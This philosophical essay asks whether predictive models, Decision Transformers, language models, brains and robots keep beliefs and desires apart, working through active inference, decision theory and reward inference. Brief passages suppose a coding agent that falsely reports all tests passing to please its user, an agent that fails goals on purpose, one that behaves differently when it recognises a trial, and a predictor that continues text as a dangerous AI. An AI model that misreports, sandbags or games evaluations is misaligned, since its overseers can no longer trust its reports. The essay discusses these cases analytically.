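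$$\text{If an expert made the choice: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$
$$\text{If the model made the choice: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

A model that uses the first formula for its own choice becomes *more* confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one of the paper's simulations, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. Models that used the second formula were mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

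In causal terms, the first formula conditions on the action, while the second treats it as an intervention, which gives no evidence about what came before. This is a technical form of the difference between finding out and deciding. A detective who sees "butter" on a shopper's list can infer that the household has run out, but the shopper can't learn whether it has by writing "butter" as a guess. He can learn that only from the results of his action, such as when he opens the fridge to put the new butter away and finds plenty there.

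Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action, which explains the luck problem in the same terms. When the owner asks for 10, she is making a choice, but the model conditions on her request as if it were evidence that the gamble will succeed.

A machine doesn't gain a desire, however, by distinguishing its own choices from its evidence. It could do this perfectly and still pick slot machines at random, without preferring any result.

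To prevent the delusion, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and then show it what the expert would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's action from a record that includes its own earlier actions. This method needs an expert who is available during training, because recorded demonstrations are not enough in general. In principle, reinforcement learning should help too, because the model itself produces the earlier outputs in its training runs.

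### Steering a language model with a prompt

Suppose the coding agent guesses and writes "The fault is in the date parser." In the training text, programmers who wrote such sentences had usually checked, so the sentence is good evidence of where the fault is. A pure predictor continuing its own text will treat its guess as equally good evidence and may spend the next hour on the date parser. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the truth is evident from the rest of the text, such as a clear error message, and more harm when the text is ambiguous.

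A prompt steers a model through the same kind of inference. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that to predict a text well, a model has to infer something about what its author believes and wants. In a small demonstration, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author: some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, even where they conflicted. He trained a network on 10,000 articles without author labels. The articles it generated contradicted one another, but each contained only statements that one type of author would make. Andreas could identify the type of author from the network's activity with 98% accuracy, and could also use that activity to steer what it wrote.

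He concludes that a model trained on many authors has no beliefs as a whole, and that the beliefs belong to whichever author or character it is modelling at the time. Given a prompt in which Pat was a physicist, GPT-3, an older model, wrote that she predicted a bowling ball and a leaf would fall together in a vacuum. When the prompt was changed so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that she expected the ball to land first. A user who begins a prompt with "The following code is by an expert" is choosing an author, much as someone using a Decision Transformer chooses a return.

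*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns of a problem similar to the luck problem: asking a predictor for a better output means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Suppose a user asks for the text of a plan so good that only one human author in a million could write it. If the model estimates that one document in ten thousand comes from a dangerous AI that could easily write such a plan, it should assign about a 99% probability to the AI being the author, and continue the text as that AI would. If one person in a hundred could write the plan, that probability falls to about 1%. The paper still holds that conditioning on a good outcome can work much better than just hoping for one, mainly when the model assigns a low probability to such an AI already existing.

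This reasoning applies best to base models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human preferences predict ordinary text worse than the base models they came from, and that further training on prediction did not fully restore this ability. So an assistant's response is not just a forecast of how the text would continue.

### Where the goal is

If a conditioned model has a state with the world-to-mind direction of fit, it is not obvious where that state is. The desire of the person who typed the target explains why the target is there. But it doesn't explain how the robot can still find its way round a chair that someone leaves in its path after she has gone home.

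The target itself is a better candidate for a desire. It persists when the robot gets evidence that it hasn't succeeded yet, as a desire should on Smith's test, and the owner can change what the robot does by changing the target alone. Andreas suggests that a desire in a network is a part of its state that doesn't depend on what it has observed but strongly affects what it does. The opening target fits this description. Later targets depend on the rewards received, but only as a shopper's list depends on which items he has crossed off.

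The target alone doesn't give a network a goal, though. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) found that simple policies trained with advantage labels often ignore them. Replacing the true labels with random ones hardly changed the direction in which training moved the network. Conditioning such a policy on "high advantage" therefore gives it no goal. Even in a network that does respond to a target of 10, the information about what earns 10 is only in the weights. And, like the chess spectator, someone could enter 10 only to find out how a past user had probably earned it.

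So the best answer for a Decision Transformer is that the target has the world-to-mind direction of fit only as part of the whole system, in which the network responds to the target and a program carries out the predicted actions. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper may be carrying a list that his wife wrote, but it directs his shopping because he is buying what is on it.

The goal can also move from the command into the weights. Schmidhuber suggests that once a network has learned to follow commands for high reward, developers can train a smaller one, with no command input, to copy its successful runs. The network that Omori and colleagues trained on only the best runs takes no target as input either. A robot controlled by either network may behave just like one that is always asked for a high return, but its goal is mixed in the weights with what it has learned about the world. As with the robot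 that follows arrows, changing that goal means retraining.

A prompted language model can be in either position. Suppose the coding agent's prompt describes a careful programmer who wants all the tests to pass. On Andreas's view, the desire belongs to the character, and the model represents it much as a novelist might. But the harness carries out the character's commands, changing real files until the tests pass, so the description functions as a desire. If someone deleted the description from the prompt, a base model might well write about something else. A model trained by reinforcement learning on test results might go on fixing the code, and its goal would then be at least partly in its weights.

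## Whether predictions can replace desires in brains and robots

A Decision Transformer gets its target from a user, but Nora's wish for tea has no such source. A Humean would call her wish a desire, separate from anything she predicts. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think her predictions are enough, without a separate desire.

Their theory, predictive processing, holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and compares them with the signals that arrive. The difference is the prediction error, which the brain can reduce in two ways. If Nora expects a full mug and it feels light when she lifts it, her brain can revise the prediction. If she expects to be warm and feels cold, she can put on a jumper, which makes the prediction come true. Theorists call acting in this way active inference, a name they also use for a mathematical theory of perception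 and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues.

### The handshake robot

A robot built to shake hands had an expectation of how a handshake goes. One parameter set how far the robot revised this expectation when the other person's hand moved differently. At a low setting, the robot did not revise its expectation, and its handshake was forceful. At a high setting, it revised the expectation completely, and its handshake was weak.

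The account of this robot is second-hand and includes no measurements, but invented numbers can show how it might work. Suppose the robot expects the hands to rise 10 centimetres and the other person raises hers only 4. If $k$ is the parameter, the new expectation is

$$10 - k\,(10 - 4)$$

With $k = 0.1$ the robot now predicts a height of 9.4 centimetres, and its motor pushes the hands towards that height. With $k = 0.9$ it predicts 4.6 centimetres, and the motor hardly pushes.

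In theories of the brain, the parameter $k$ depends on precision, which is roughly how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. In the simplest case, $k$ is the precision of the senses divided by the sum of the precisions of the senses and the prediction. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the senses, $k = 0.1$.

The robot's expectation works like a desire because it has a low $k$ and also drives a motor, so it meets both halves of Michael Smith's test. A low $k$ alone isn't enough, since a weather program that corrected only a tenth of each error would revise its forecasts slowly but do nothing to make it rain.

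### Desires as firm predictions

On Friston's account, Nora raises her arm because her brain predicts the sensations of an arm already raised. Her reflexes then move the arm, which reduces the prediction error. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes how the theory extends to a hungry rat, which presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry in the future. It quotes a paper Friston co-wrote: "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 2020 that desires are predictions over various stretches of time, and that a desire's strength is the precision of the prediction.

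The well-known objection to replacing desires with predictions is the dark-room problem. An animal that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room, where it would correctly predict darkness and silence. The usual reply is that animals also have "optimistic" predictions, such as a full stomach and a body temperature near 37°C. As the animal gets hungry, its sensations stop matching these predictions, and it can reduce the error only by leaving to eat.

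This answers the simplest version of the problem, but *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of related concerns. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein 2018) argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. A short note, *Predictive Processing* (Klein 2020), adds that correcting errors takes time, which an animal doesn't have when a lion is approaching.

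Klein's argument about contaminated water, set out in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024), shows where the computation comes from. Suppose a woman drinks because she firmly predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". Evidence mustn't weaken this prediction, or going thirsty for a long time would teach her that she doesn't drink. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change. She could have started with "unless the water is contaminated", but she would need a similar exception for every other situation that might arise. A Humean can explain this more briefly by saying that she no longer wants the water and her other beliefs stay the same.

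Clark could reply that her brain lowers the precision of the prediction when she hears about the water. Something must then set the precision to suit her needs, and Junker and colleagues suspect that this would reintroduce desire. Their suspicion isn't a proof, but a defender of Clark's view would have to explain how precision changes without relying on what she wants.

### A hand by one's side and a hand on the mug

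Yon and colleagues object that one state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. In active inference, the brain avoids this conflict by giving less weight to sensations from the arm until the movement is complete. But people do keep track of their movements, and they correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

The handshake robot has the same difficulty, because no value of $k$ gives it both an accurate record and a strong push. With $k = 0.1$ it pushes hard but records the hands' height as 9.4 centimetres when they are at 4. With $k = 0.9$ the record is nearly right, but the robot barely pushes. The designer could store the measured height beside the expected one, but the robot would then have one state that fits the world and another that drives the motor.

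A defender of the view that predictions can replace desires could reply that the brain has many levels, so a high level might predict that the hand is on the mug while a lower one tracks where the hand actually is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and deny only that the whole brain could do without the distinction. The reply may well be correct, but it gives the jobs of guiding the hand and tracking its position to different states.

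The clinical evidence is less decisive. Some people with addictions expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe have no effect. These cases show that wanting something differs from expecting to enjoy it. But a defender of the view that predictions can replace desires could still say that the addict firmly predicts *taking* the drug.

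### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Junker and colleagues argue that both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. The version with optimistic predictions has only one kind of state. In 2015, however, Friston and his colleagues introduced models that compare possible plans and give each one a score, its expected free energy. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write the score in a form equivalent to this:

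$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{-E_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{preferences}} \;-\; \underbrace{E_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{expected information}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $o$ is what the agent would observe and $s$ is the hidden state of the world. The agent's predictions are $q$, and its preferences are $\tilde p$, which gives a high probability to the observations it favours. The other term measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Lower scores are better, and if the agent has no prior leaning towards any plan, the probability of each plan is proportional to $\exp(-G)$.

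Suppose a robot can go to either of two chargers. The first works eight times in ten, and the second works one time in ten. The robot already knows these odds and would learn nothing about the world from either charger, so only the preference term matters. The preferences in the top row give "charged" a probability of 0.9 and "not charged" a probability of 0.1.

| What fills the place of $\tilde p$ | $G$, good charger | $G$, bad charger | Probability of choosing the good one |
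|---|---|---|---|
| "Charged" 0.9 | 0.54 | 2.08 | 0.82 |
| "Charged" 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| The robot's own predictions for each plan | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The robot's predictions are the same in the top two rows, but its choice reverses. *Federated inference and belief sharing* lists expected utility as a special case of expected free energy, and this example fits that case, with $\log \tilde p(o)$ as the utility of each outcome.

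The bottom row tests the claim that preferences are just predictions. If the robot scores each plan against the outcomes it predicts for that plan, it slightly favours the bad charger, because a charger that nearly always fails is more predictable than one that usually works. This is a small version of the dark-room problem. No defender of the claim proposes using these predictions as preferences, but the row shows that $\tilde p$ has to differ from what the agent expects on the evidence.

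The information term also helps with the dark room problem. If two rooms are equally likely to contain the charger, a plan that reveals its location scores 0.69 lower for that reason alone. Even an agent with no preferences would therefore go out and explore.

### Can a predictive mind be Humean?

In the standard programs, one table (A) gives the probability of each observation in each state, another (B) gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each plan, and a third (C) holds the preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue, and comes to expect blue (table A), but it still prefers red (table C). Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires in Hume's sense, because its preferences guide its choice of plan and don't change when its beliefs about the world do.

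Friston and his co-authors describe the same preferences as beliefs. According to a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, an agent that prefers one plan to another just believes that it will follow that plan and experience its results. But in this literature a "belief" is any probability distribution. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, which itself uses the theory, says the word needn't refer to beliefs in the ordinary sense. So calling table C a belief doesn't give it the mind-to-world direction of fit. By Michael Smith's test, table C is a desire, because it doesn't change when the agent sees blue, and the agent will head for red if it can.

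The question is harder if the agent also learns its preferences. In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed that it could do so by Bayesian updating, so that it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village, ordering at random from a menu it can't read. By chance it gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it starts to order spaghetti more and ends up eating it every night for the rest of its life. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

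Junker and colleagues infer that preferences must change in their own, non-Bayesian way, because otherwise the agent could hardly like one thing and expect another. This is a good objection to the learning rule, although people do sometimes come to like what is familiar. It is a weaker objection to the separation itself, because even if the spaghetti eater's tables had come to agree, a programmer could alter table C alone, and the agent would order something else with the same expectations about what each order brings.

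Junker and colleagues' other objection is that optimistic predictions can't break ties. If a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay, and its predictions of eating each are equally precise, nothing favours either bale. But equal desires wouldn't break the tie either, and they themselves suggest that an intention may be needed. The case therefore doesn't help a Humean who recognises only beliefs and desires.

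In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion from the everyday idea that people act on beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that some terms in expected free energy play the role of desire, although no term in the mathematics has that name. In their simulations, a precision parameter represents how strong the desire is.

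Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still thinks the division is unnecessary. He treats desire as an inference that begins with the agent's feelings and ends by setting the precision of its plans. He links desire to the ability to hold back, which bacteria lack but honeybees have, since a bee can watch another's dance to the end before it flies. This may be a good account of what *feeling* a desire adds. But his agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, so it still needs preferred states to score the plans against.

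Friston also has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular model of the brain. According to his free energy principle, anything that keeps its form over time will at least appear to predict its surroundings and act to reduce its errors. Some defenders of the principle conclude that goals and rewards don't really exist. Yon and colleagues note that the principle covers a birch tree as well as a brain, and Junker and colleagues reply that if a system need only behave *as if* it reduced its errors, desires may be what make it behave that way. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, similarly argue that predictive processing is a modelling tool flexible enough to fit anything. Because the principle applies to a birch tree as well as to Nora, it can't show that Nora has no desires.

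### Goals in the prior or in a separate variable

Control as inference keeps the model of the world unchanged and adds a variable $O$ that represents things going well. Active inference puts the goal into the prior over observations instead of adding a variable, which biases the model towards observations the agent favours. Millidge and colleagues wrote both methods in the same notation to find out what difference this makes. They began with a model without either kind of goal, and noted that inference in it won't produce useful behaviour by itself.

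They found that the agents explore differently. The active inference agent looks for informative observations because of the information term, while the control as inference agent only makes its actions more random.

The other difference is that active inference has one less "degree of freedom", or thing that can vary separately. This is clearest in a variant where the goal alters the probability of each observation in a given state. Suppose the robot's probability of being charged at the bad charger is accurately set at 0.1, and the designer changes it to 0.9 because being charged is the goal. The robot no longer has the accurate figure, whereas with a separate $O$ it could keep the 0.1 and still aim to be charged. Millidge and colleagues therefore associate control as inference with accurate perception that then guides action, and active inference with biased perception that isn't a separate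 stage from action.

This contrast matters less than it seems to for whether predictions can replace desires. Expected free energy still represents what the agent expects ($q$) separately from what it prefers ($\tilde p$), and a designer can change either alone. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) needs no explicit reward function, but its model has one factor for preferred observations and another for how observations depend on the state. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from control as inference.

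*Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) shows that in a limiting case an active inference controller is the same as a PI controller, a standard device that can hold a car at a set speed. If the set speed is 100 km/h and the car is doing 90, the controller works from the difference, so it needs both numbers even if one calls the set speed a firm prediction.

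## What behaviour alone can show about beliefs and desires

A car that holds a steady 90 km/h may have a controller set to 90 and an accurate speedometer, or one set to 100 and a speedometer that reads 10 km/h too high. An engineer can open the controller and read both numbers. Someone at the roadside sees only the car's speed, which fits both explanations. Nora's neighbours are in the same position when they try to infer her beliefs and desires from her behaviour.

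### One ranking, many pairs

Nora has planned a picnic. She would be glad to hear that the day will be dry and sorry to hear that it will rain. Her neighbour Tom, using Jeffrey's decision theory, says that she thinks dry weather and rain are equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. Ruth says that Nora thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain and values them at 2/3 and −2, so rain would be three times as bad as dry weather would be good. To compare the two accounts, suppose Nora also ranks some news that depends on the toss of a fair coin.

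| News | Tom: probability | Tom: value | Ruth: probability | Ruth: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Dry, or rain and heads | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
| Dry or rain (no news) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain, or dry and heads | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.40 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both accounts put the five items in the same order, so Nora's preferences can't show which of her neighbours is right. Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* explains why by multiplying each item's probability by its value. Call the result $Q$. When two incompatible events are combined, their probabilities add up and so do their $Q$s, and the value of the combination is $Q$ divided by $P$. Ruth has kept Tom's $Q$s and changed only the probabilities:

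$$P' = P + \tfrac{1}{2}Q = P\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}V) \qquad\qquad V' = \frac{Q}{P'} = \frac{V}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}V}$$

Since $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does, the order stays the same. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found the general form of the change:

$$P' = P\,(cV + d) \qquad\qquad V' = \frac{aV + b}{cV + d}$$

Ruth's numbers are $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1/2$ and $d = 1$. Other numbers work too, if they meet three conditions. $ad - bc$ must be positive, so that the order doesn't reverse. $cV + d$ must be positive for every possible piece of news, so that the probabilities stay positive. And $cV + d$ must equal 1 for "dry or rain", so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

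Probabilities must be positive, which limits how far the accounts can differ. If lightning might strike the picnic, an outcome with a value of −3, Ruth's formula would give it a negative probability. If Nora's values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, $c$ would have to be 0, and only one set of probabilities would fit. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) mention this way of getting a unique answer in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. They also mention taking Nora's judgements about which events are likelier as given, but then her neighbours need to know more than her preferences.

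Tom and Ruth disagree about more than the exact numbers, because Tom thinks Nora has no view on which weather is likelier. In Jeffrey's theory, different probability functions that fit the same preferences must rank some events differently. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two functions that ranked every event in the same order of likelihood would be the same function. Watching Nora learn doesn't settle their disagreement either, because if both neighbours update the probabilities they attribute to her on whatever she learns, their accounts still agree about her preferences.

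Some of the alternative accounts are odd, though. In Demski's example, a traveller has to go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). She goes left. Ruth's formula also explains this choice, but it gives the world with the golden city a probability of 67% if she goes left and 29% if she goes right, as if her choice were evidence about which world she is in. Ortega and colleagues call that kind of reasoning a delusion. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary account, but it comes from what sensible people believe, not from the traveller's choice.

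### Bets and the value of a prize

Betting seems to offer a better test. If Nora doesn't care whether she gets £1 if it rains or £1 if it stays dry, it is natural to infer that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Leonard Savage defined probability through choices like this. He proved that if a person's preferences obey his axioms, exactly one probability function represents those preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains.

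Ruth can still reply that Nora thinks rain unlikely but would find the pound more useful in the rain, when she would need a bus home. If the pound is worth 2/3 to her on a dry day and 2 on a wet one, the bets are equally good, since 0.75 × 2/3 and 0.25 × 2 are both 0.5. In general, an observer can multiply the probability of each state of the world by any positive number, divide the values in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probabilities and values will fit the person's choices just as well.

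Savage rules this out by assuming that an outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world. Describing outcomes more fully, so that "a pound in the rain" and "a pound on a dry day" count as different prizes, might make this assumption true, but it conflicts with his requirement that for every outcome there be an act that produces it in every state. No act gives Nora a pound in the rain on a dry day. So his probabilities are unique only because he makes an assumption about her values that her bets can't confirm. If Ruth is right about Nora, Savage's method gives the wrong probability.

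Nora may still have definite beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common objection to arguments like Savage's, that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. Its entry *Decision Theory* also says that most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices. They can therefore accept that the judgement has causes an observer can't see.

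### Working out a reward from behaviour

Engineers sometimes try to infer a reward function from what a person or machine does, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. They face a similar ambiguity even if the machine always acts in the best way. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$ and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, without changing which policy is best:

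$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount for delay, which is 0.9 for the robot on the three-by-three grid. Over a whole route, the additions cancel, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting square, which is the same for every route.

Suppose the designer uses the grid robot's own value function as $\Phi$, with 0 for the charger. The reward for reaching the charger falls from 1 to 0, and every other move on a shortest route also has a reward of 0. Moving left from the centre wastes time and has a reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. A robot that is penalised slightly for every wasted move and gets no reward for charging therefore takes the same routes as one that is rewarded only for charging. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because both rewards rank complete routes from the same square in the same order.

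A worse problem arises if the agent may be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit. Suppose Nora makes tea every afternoon. All these descriptions fit:

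- She wants tea and plans well.
- She wants nothing, and her planner makes tea whatever she wants.
- At each moment she wants only to make the movement she is about to make.
- She wants to avoid tea, and her planner always does the worst it can for her.

More observation wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Nora would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest description wouldn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. By this measure, the accounts in which Nora wants nothing, or wants only her next movement, are close to the simplest possible, because they need only a list of what she does and a few extra lines. The account in which she wants to avoid tea is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner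 minimise instead of maximise.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a real person would be much longer than these. It would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

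The unproved part of the argument is doubtful, because a sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot may follow 9,999 arrows, but the shortest program that produces those arrows is probably a planner with a destination. An account on which the robot wants only to follow its arrows would also have to contain that program, making it slightly longer. Physicists rely on simplicity for the same reason. They could treat the whole history of the universe as one enormous law, but that law would be longer than the equations that generate the history.

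This defence of simplicity works well for the robot because the robot has a planner and a destination. A brain might not divide that way, and then the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain nothing that corresponds to a planner or a destination. Simplicity also does little to rule out the account with the signs reversed. A dispositional theory of desire rules out that account by definition, because it counts anyone disposed to do what she thinks will get her tea as wanting tea. But the definition doesn't settle whether someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number has made a mistake or now wants the chocolate more.

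### What changes when the observer sets the goal

An owner can learn more about her robot by giving it different destinations than by only watching it. If it goes to whichever square she names, she can reject the explanation that it wants nothing and moves by habit. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that she can also work out what its actions do, using only its responses to enough different goals.

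Their theorem is about an agent that takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent needn't be perfect, but for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $p$ is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat p$ with

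$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and a maximum depth of 101 gives an estimate within 0.06 of the true probability. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

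The recovery procedure uses goals that work like bets. Suppose one square of a floor is slippery, so moving up from it succeeds 80% of the time. The owner tells the robot to turn left or right, then try the move ten times. Turning left meets the goal if at most $r$ of the tries succeed, and turning right meets it if more than $r$ succeed. She repeats the request with different values of $r$.

A perfect robot turns right when $r = 7$, because that gives a 68% chance of success, and left when $r = 8$, because that gives a 62% chance. The owner can infer from this switch that the move works about eight times in ten. By repeating the test for every action in every square, she can build a complete world model without looking inside the robot.

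Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a method that needs a much smaller set of goals. The owner might ask the robot to choose between one slip and several successful moves in a row. If the robot chooses seven successes over one slip, but one slip over eight successes, the move must work between 79.7% and 81.2% of the time.

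These choices are much like Savage's bets, with meeting the goal as the prize. The theorem assumes that the agent is good at meeting goals, however they are met, so the problem of the pound in the rain doesn't arise. It also assumes that the owner knows which goal the agent is pursuing. Richens and colleagues contrast their method, which infers the world model from behaviour and the goal, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Neither method infers both from behaviour alone.

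The method can still work when the agent is less reliable than the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random moves in a world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was useless. Yet the recovered models had a low average error, and that error fell as the agents learned to meet deeper goals.

But an agent that aims only at the result of its next action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour of this kind reveals nothing definite about the probabilities, because the agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

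Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is less than a half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between turning left and turning right would have at least half the best possible chance of success and reveal nothing. Surprisingly, the theorem also holds when the agent can't fully see which state it is in, even if all the states look the same to it. This is because the goals have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can move at random until it has made enough tries, and it may meet a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent also has to be quick, and that it does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes.

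Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan. A giant table listing the right move for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it would represent the world separately from the goals. So the theorem shows that a versatile agent must have the information a belief would supply, but not how the agent stores it. This is the theorem's main limit for deciding whether one state can be both a belief and a desire.

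### Language models with unknown goals

The owner of a language model can't assume that the model is pursuing the goal in its prompt. Suppose the coding agent reports that all the tests pass when one has failed. It may have misread the results and be trying to tell the truth, or it may have read them correctly and be trying to please the user. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling such a report as strategic deception requires claims about both the model's beliefs and its goals. They think this is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no definite answer.

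They compare the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second, simpler explanation is more likely. Researchers can test a language model similarly, by changing the prompt and seeing how its behaviour changes. But a prompt meant to give the model a reason to lie may instead change what it believes, so that its false statement is honest. The method of Richens and colleagues doesn't avoid this problem, because if a model failed at some goals on purpose, its choices could give a false picture of what it knows.

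Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical. They discuss a measure that scores a system's goal-directedness by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a given goal as well as possible. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze would score highly. But the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something yellow, and the goal can always be described in more detail. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to look for cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't an objective measure of the system itself.

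Their examples support a weaker conclusion. If someone put white cheese in one corner and yellow plastic in another, the mouse's choice would be evidence about what it wants, though it would leave many finer distinctions unsettled. The owner of a coding agent doesn't need to settle them all. She mainly wants to know whether the agent is trying to write working code or only to pass the tests, and she can give it a task in which faulty code would pass. The code it wrote would be good evidence unless the agent recognised the task as a trial and behaved differently as a result.

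## Whether trained networks store facts and goals separately

A programmer who writes a planner for a robot decides where to store the map and the destination. When a trained network controls the robot instead, nobody makes that decision, and several arrangements can produce the same behaviour. One way to tell them apart is to move the reward and see what the robot does before it relearns.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left room leads to charger A, which gives 10 units of charge, and charger B, which gives 6. The right room leads to C, which gives 4, and D, which gives nothing. Every trip takes two moves, so delay doesn't matter. After training, the robot always goes left and then to A.

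Then A breaks. The owner carries the robot straight to A, where it gets no charge, and carries it back to the hall. The best reward is now at B.

### Four designs in one maze

A robot with a Q-table stores six numbers, one for each move it can make. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the usual learning rule, which without a discount for delay is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

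Here $r$ is the reward the robot received, $s'$ is where it ended up, and $\eta$ sets how far one result shifts the estimate. An entry changes only when the robot itself makes the corresponding move, so carrying the robot to A changes nothing, and on its next trip it goes to the dead charger. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the entry for A loses a tenth of its value on each failed trip and falls below 6 after five failures.

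A planner stores where each door leads separately from the reward each charger gives. When the owner takes the planner to A, it changes only A's reward, from 10 to 0. It then adds up the rewards along each route and goes left, then on to B.

The successor representation is a compromise between the two. For each move, the robot stores a prediction $M$ of how often it will visit each place if it goes on behaving as it usually does. It keeps the rewards $R$ in a separate list and multiplies:

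$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde s} M(s,a,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s)$$

$M$ predicts that going left leads to one visit to A and none to B, so the value of going left drops at once from 10 to 0. Going right still leads to C and is worth 4. The robot therefore switches immediately to going right, which is the wrong way, because its prediction about the left room was based on choosing A there. Carvalho and colleagues say that such estimates are usually "a good first guess" and that human learning shows something similar.

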